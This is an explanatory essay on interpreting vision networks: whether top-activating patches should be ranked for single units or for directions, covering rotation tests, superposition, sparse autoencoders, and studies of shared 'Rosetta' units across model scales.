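Anyone who publishes top patches should name the dataset and say which part of it they used, how many images that part contains, and whether the network trained on them. If they pooled datasets, they should also give the proportions. If they used an automated method to label the unit, they should report the method's vocabulary, how common the concept is in the images, and how often resampling the images gave the same label. They should also show each patch's activation and report the unit's highest activation on any other dataset they tried. If the best patch shown reaches only half of that value, the display is missing an important part of what the unit responds to.

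## Whether single units are the right thing to rank patches for

Showing the top patches for one unit makes sense only if the unit is a sensible thing to examine. But each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of many units' activations, so the network can respond to a combination that no single unit represents. Researchers disagree about whether to rank patches for units or for such combinations, called directions.

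### Ranking patches by a direction

Let φ(*x*) be the list of activations of a layer's *n* units for a patch *x*. A direction *v* is another list of *n* numbers, and the score of the patch is the dot product of the two:

$$\langle \phi(x), v \rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

In a convolutional layer, *v* has one weight per channel, and the weighted sum of the channels is a new grid of scores over the image. Sorting the patches, removing overlaps and displaying the top ones then work as before. A single unit is the case where one entry of *v* is 1 and the rest are 0.

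In this invented example, two units both respond to dogs and lamps.

| Patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | 4 × unit 1 − 3 × unit 2 | 4 × unit 2 − 3 × unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a dog | 8 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Dog beside a lamp | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Bright lamp | 6 | 8 | 0 | 14 |
| Small dog | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Dim lamp | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

The top three patches for each unit include both dogs and lamps, so a reader would conclude that both units respond to a mixture. The direction (4, −3) gives a positive score only to patches with a dog, and (−3, 4) only to patches with a lamp. The layer therefore separates the two concepts perfectly, although neither unit does so alone.

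### Random directions with coherent top images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned whether single units are special. They chose random directions in a layer's activation space, found the held-out images whose activations had the highest dot products with each direction, and compared them with the top images for single units. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The top images for random directions in AlexNet also seemed to have a common theme. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the layer's whole activation space rather than in individual units.

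The evidence is a few rows of pictures, judged by eye and not counted. Handwritten digits also look fairly similar to one another anyway. The AlexNet result probably arises because images of the same kind tend to have similar activations, and so get similar scores along any direction. The top of the ranking will then often come from the few kinds that happen to score highest. Ten pictures of similar dogs look coherent even if the direction has no particular connection with dogs.

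Even so, if a random direction can produce a coherent set of top patches, then coherent patches alone don't show that a unit is a natural part of how the network represents images.

### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues tested the same idea with Network Dissection, which scores a unit on the whole dataset rather than on its top images. They applied a random rotation *Q* to the 256 channels of conv5 in a scene-trained AlexNet. The rotation replaces the 256 units with 256 new directions at right angles to one another, each a mix of all the old units.

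The rotation loses no information. If *f*(*x*) is the layer's output, *Q* is the rotation and *g* is the rest of the network, the rotated activations are *r* = *Qf*(*x*), and a modified network *g*′(*r*) = *g*(*Q*<sup>T</sup>*r*) undoes the rotation and gives the same answers. If most directions corresponded to some nameable concept, the rotated layer should match about as many concepts as the original, but it matched 80% fewer. Smaller rotations had smaller effects.

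*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports ten repetitions of the full rotation on AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on a newer set of scenes, and the number of matched concepts fell in both. When the upper layers of the scene network were retrained, accuracy was 51.7% with a rotation and 51.9% without one. The rotated activations were therefore nearly as useful for classification as the original ones, although they matched far fewer concepts.

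Both groups' observations can be right, because Szegedy and colleagues looked at top patches while Bau and colleagues measured overlap with labelled concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* shows a random combination of units whose top patches look like those of a consistent head detector. Over the whole dataset, however, the combination overlaps with labelled heads less well than the best single unit does.

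Rectification distinguishes units from other directions because it sets negative values to zero separately for each unit. Rotating the activations before this step would change which values become zero, while a rotation afterwards is easy to undo. In a transformer, the units inside the small fully connected network go through a similar step. The numbers in the token itself don't, so there is less reason to expect each of those numbers to have its own meaning.

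Bau and colleagues also found fewer matched concepts in a network trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training. They suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns. Single units may therefore be more special under some training methods than others.

The rotation test is limited because it compares units only with random directions. A direction chosen to fit a concept might do better than any unit.

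### How many units a concept needs

In neuroscience, a "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one specific thing, such as one's grandmother. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, looked for the equivalent in AlexNet. To qualify, a channel had to respond strongly to every member of a class and to nothing else. They measured how well each of the 256 conv5 channels separated each of the 20 PASCAL classes from the others.

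Agrawal and colleagues found a small number of such channels, but for most classes a classifier needed about 30 to 40 channels to reach 90% of the performance it had with all of them. They also replaced each activation with 1 if it was above zero and 0 otherwise, which barely reduced performance. This suggests that, for these tasks, which units are active matters more than how strongly they respond, which is awkward for a method that sorts images by the strength of one unit's response.

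Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared the best single channel for a concept with the best weighted combination. They began with Network Dissection's masks of each channel's most active positions. For each of 682 concepts with labelled pixels, they learned a weight *w<sub>k</sub>* for every channel *k* and predicted the concept's location with

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\right)$$

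Here *A<sub>k</sub>* is the channel's activation and *T<sub>k</sub>* is its threshold. The bracket equals 1 where the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The prediction includes a pixel if that value is above one half.

On held-out images, combinations of channels beat single channels on average, and by up to four times for some colours. Performance at conv5 peaked at 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. In another task, where the classifier only decided whether an image contained the concept, scenes needed about 15 channels and most other categories levelled off by about 50.

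The figure of 128 for colours probably exaggerates how widely the network spreads them. The labels assign every pixel one of 11 colours, so an average colour covers about 9% of pixels. Each channel's mask covers only 0.5%, so it would take at least 18 channels to cover an average colour, even if each detected that colour perfectly.

These results are good evidence that most concepts are spread over several units, but weaker evidence that the network itself uses the learned directions. A program trained to detect sheep can improve by giving some weight to a channel for grass, because sheep often stand on grass. The weights show what information is available in the layer, which could still contain a unit that responds only to sheep.

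Fong and Vedaldi argue that at least some concepts must share channels, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts a network might need for a complicated scene. Conv5 has 256 channels, and they tested 1,189 concepts.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

Many units seem to be shared between different subjects. When Nguyen and colleagues optimised images for units in AlexNet's fully connected layers, one fc6 unit kept producing a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, wherever the optimisation started. Other units consistently produced a single subject, such as an arch or a quail-like bird.

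Superposition is a popular explanation for polysemantic units like the dog-and-bathtub one. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes it as a network encoding more features than it has directions at right angles to each other. A feature here is any property of the image that the network represents.

Suppose a layer represents three features with two numbers. It can give them three evenly spaced directions: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). A later unit can detect A by taking the dot product of those two numbers with (1, 0) and rectifying the result.

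| Features in the image | Dot product with (1, 0) | After rectification |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | −0.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Rectification removes the false signal from B when A is absent, but when both are present, A appears at half its true strength. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of images, at least one of the others accompanies A about 2% of the time, so these errors are rare. Directions interfere less in larger layers. Two random directions among 256 units typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/16, which leaves room for many more than 256 features, as long as few are active at once. But a typical unit then takes part in many features, and its top patches may show several of them.

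A mixed display may have explanations other than superposition. Dravid and colleagues point out that a unit for cats and dogs has one meaning if the category is mammals and two if the categories are species. The same ambiguity affects the unit whose top regions include dog faces and dot arrays.

An experiment by Bau and colleagues gives mixed support for the idea that concepts share units because there are too few units. They replaced the fully connected layers with a simpler output stage, then tripled the number of channels in conv5 to 768. The wider layer matched many more concepts, as expected if units had been scarce. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few more, although the list of labels may have limited the count.

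*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* notes that scaling all the activations in a layer can switch later units on or off, even though the direction stays the same. If a later unit computes max(0, *a* − 5), where *a* is an activation in the layer, it outputs 0 when *a* is 4 but 3 when *a* doubles to 8. So a direction's top patches, like a unit's, don't necessarily represent its weaker responses.

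### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

Fong and Vedaldi needed labels to find their directions. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It turns the activations *a* into a list of feature activations *z*, usually longer than *a*, and then tries to rebuild *a* from them:

$$z = \max(0, W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

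A common version adjusts the weights *W* and constants *b* to minimise

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the features' total activation, so most features stay at zero for any one image. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking *z* and enlarging the weights.

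The dog and lamp units show how the penalty leads to useful directions. The small dog has activations (4, 3). If each feature copied one unit, the penalty for this patch would be proportional to 4 + 3 = 7. A single feature with the decoder column (0.8, 0.6) can rebuild the same activations as 5 × (0.8, 0.6), which makes the penalty proportional to 5. For lamps, the penalty similarly favours a feature with the column (0.6, 0.8). To compute the dog feature without responding to lamps, the encoder has to weight the units in the ratio 4 to −3, the direction that separated dogs from lamps in the first example.

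Researchers then rank patches by each *z<sub>i</sub>*, as they would for a unit. To judge whether a feature's top images share a theme, they can look at the images, use an agent like the one in *AnyBottle*, or apply Zimmermann and colleagues' automated similarity score. Side-by-side displays of features and similar units, as in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, help readers see whether the autoencoder's features improve on the original units. The earlier questions about location, lower-ranked patches and the probe dataset also apply to features.

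### Reasons to distrust the features

Sparse features may look coherent partly because each is active for only a few images, which are quite likely to resemble one another whether or not the network treats them as a group. Random directions produced coherent top images without any training, so top patches are an even weaker test for features that training has made selective.

The penalty can also favor the wrong features. In the invented example, the dog beside the lamp has activations (7, 7), which the separate dog and lamp features rebuild with a penalty of 5 + 5 = 10. A single feature for "dog beside a lamp", with the column (0.71, 0.71), would rebuild them with a penalty of 9.9. The difference is small because the dog and lamp directions are already close together. If they were at right angles, combining them would reduce the penalty by 29%. An autoencoder with spare features can therefore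 lower its penalty by learning a combined feature for things that often occur together, even if the network represents them separately.

The features that the autoencoder finds depend on its training images and on the researcher's choices of λ and the number of features. A display therefore depends on the dataset used to learn the feature and possibly on another that supplies the patches. Anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is missing from every feature's display, although the network may still use it.

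Some of these objections apply to units too. A designer chose the number of units in each layer, and training can make one unit respond to two things that often occur together. A unit in the next layer can take a weighted sum in a feature's direction as easily as it can use one unit, so the objection that a feature isn't a physical part of the network is weaker than it sounds. One practical advantage of units is that a researcher can switch one off without trusting a second trained model. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many interpretable units in the best vision models of the time and argues that observing and manipulating them can reveal what a network has learned.

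### When theory predicts one thing per unit

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when each unit in a trained classifier should have one meaning and when a sparse autoencoder should be able to recover meanings from mixed units. They assume that a set of hidden variables, called latents, determines each image, and that the label probabilities depend on the latents in a simple way. If the layer has at least as many units as there are independent combinations of latents that matter for the labels, the best encoder represents those combinations linearly, as weighted sums. With fewer units, the best encoder generally distorts them in a way that no fixed direction can undo.

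Their result in favour of single units needs stricter conditions. There must be as many units as latents, neither activations nor latents can be negative, and training must favour small activations. The proof also makes assumptions about how the classes produce the latents. Under these conditions, each unit represents exactly one latent. Non-negative activations help because the only rotations that keep every list of non-negative values non-negative are those that reorder the values. Any rotation that mixed the latents would require some units to have negative activations, which rectification doesn't allow.

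Their result in favour of sparse autoencoders covers cases with more latents than units. A sparse method can in principle recover the latents, even though every unit is mixed, if no more than *k* latents are active in any image and two different sets of active latents never produce the same activations.

Recovering the latents is harder in practice. On synthetic data, Zhou and Klindt recovered them almost perfectly when they gave the sparse method the true latents to learn from. Without the true latents, which a real autoencoder doesn't have, the average correlation between recovered and true latents was about 0.86 with one active latent per image and fell notably as more became active. Photographs usually contain many things at once, so these results are a reason for caution about sparse autoencoder features, though they also help explain why the features can work. As Zhou and Klindt concede,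 it is also unclear whether real images have a true set of sparse latents.

They also predicted that if clear units represent real properties of images, other networks trained on similar data should have matching units. To test this on real networks, they scored each unit's clarity with Zimmermann and colleagues' automated measure and found its strongest correlation with any unit in another network. Clearer units had closer matches in all 12 comparisons among four ImageNet-trained networks. The relationship was also positive, but not statistically significant, when they compared visual neurons between two monkeys (correlations of 0.158 and 0.135).

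### Which units stay coherent as networks grow

Dravid and colleagues studied matching units on a larger scale. They ran the same 50,000 images through an image-generating model and a model such as OpenCLIP, and correlated the activations of every pair of units across the two. They counted two units as shared, or "Rosetta Neurons", if each was the other's closest match.

The vision models had between about 80 million and 5 billion parameters, and between 40,000 and 600,000 units. The number of shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with 15 times as many units has about five times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls to about a third of what it was.

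To explain this, Dravid and colleagues treat clean representation as a limited resource. Each feature *r* has an importance *w<sub>r</sub>*, which declines with its rank as *r*<sup>−β</sup>, and an isolation score *s<sub>r</sub>*, which measures how far a single unit represents that feature rather than others. A network with *N* units divides its resources to maximise

$$\sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

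The constant κ sets the size of the budget. Because of the logarithm, the benefit of making a feature clearer shrinks as it becomes clearer, so the budget spreads from the most important features to the next ones. The number of well-isolated features grows as *N*<sup>1/β</sup>. With β = 2, four times as many units isolate only twice as many features, and the rest remain mixed. The model also predicts that the isolated features become cleaner as the network grows, which fits GPT-5.4's judgements that shared units became more coherent with size while the others became less coherent. The pattern also appeared in another family of vision models, DINOv2, and in the image generators.

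Dravid and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.4, by testing whether it could predict which images would activate a unit. They showed it the top 20 images for a randomly chosen unit, then ten new ones, five from just below the top 20 and five from the lower half of the ranking. It classified 79% correctly, compared with 50% by chance. But it missed 30% of the activating images, so the pattern it found in the top 20 often didn't cover even the next five.

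The proportion of units judged coherent also fell as the number of images displayed rose from 2 to 50, but the gap between shared and other units stayed about the same. This supports the comparison between the two groups but not any particular figure for how many units have one meaning. The images were also generated rather than photographed. In a check of the matching step, generated images gave about 93% as many shared units as real photographs, with an overlap of roughly 0.8 between the two sets.

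DINOv3 was an exception, because its number of shared units didn't rise steadily with model size. Its training adds constraints on the intermediate layers, and Dravid and colleagues suspect these constraints change how features are arranged among units.

These results favour choosing units carefully before ranking patches for them. A unit that also appears in an independently trained network is more likely to give a coherent display, but such units make up a smaller share of larger networks. Most of the remaining units may be better studied through directions in activation space.

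### Comparing units and features fairly

A fair comparison would test units and sparse autoencoder features in the same way. Researchers would sample both at random from the same layer, along with random directions and features from an autoencoder trained on the activations of an untrained network. They would match the samples for how often they are active, because a rarely active feature may be easier to label. For each one, they would write a label from patches at several activation levels and use it to predict activations on a different dataset. They would then remove the unit or feature and check whether the network's output changed as expected from the label.

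If features did better than units on both predictions, and clearly better than the controls, it would be better to rank patches for features, at least in that layer. If their displays were more coherent but their predictions were no better, the autoencoder would mostly have made the displays easier to name.
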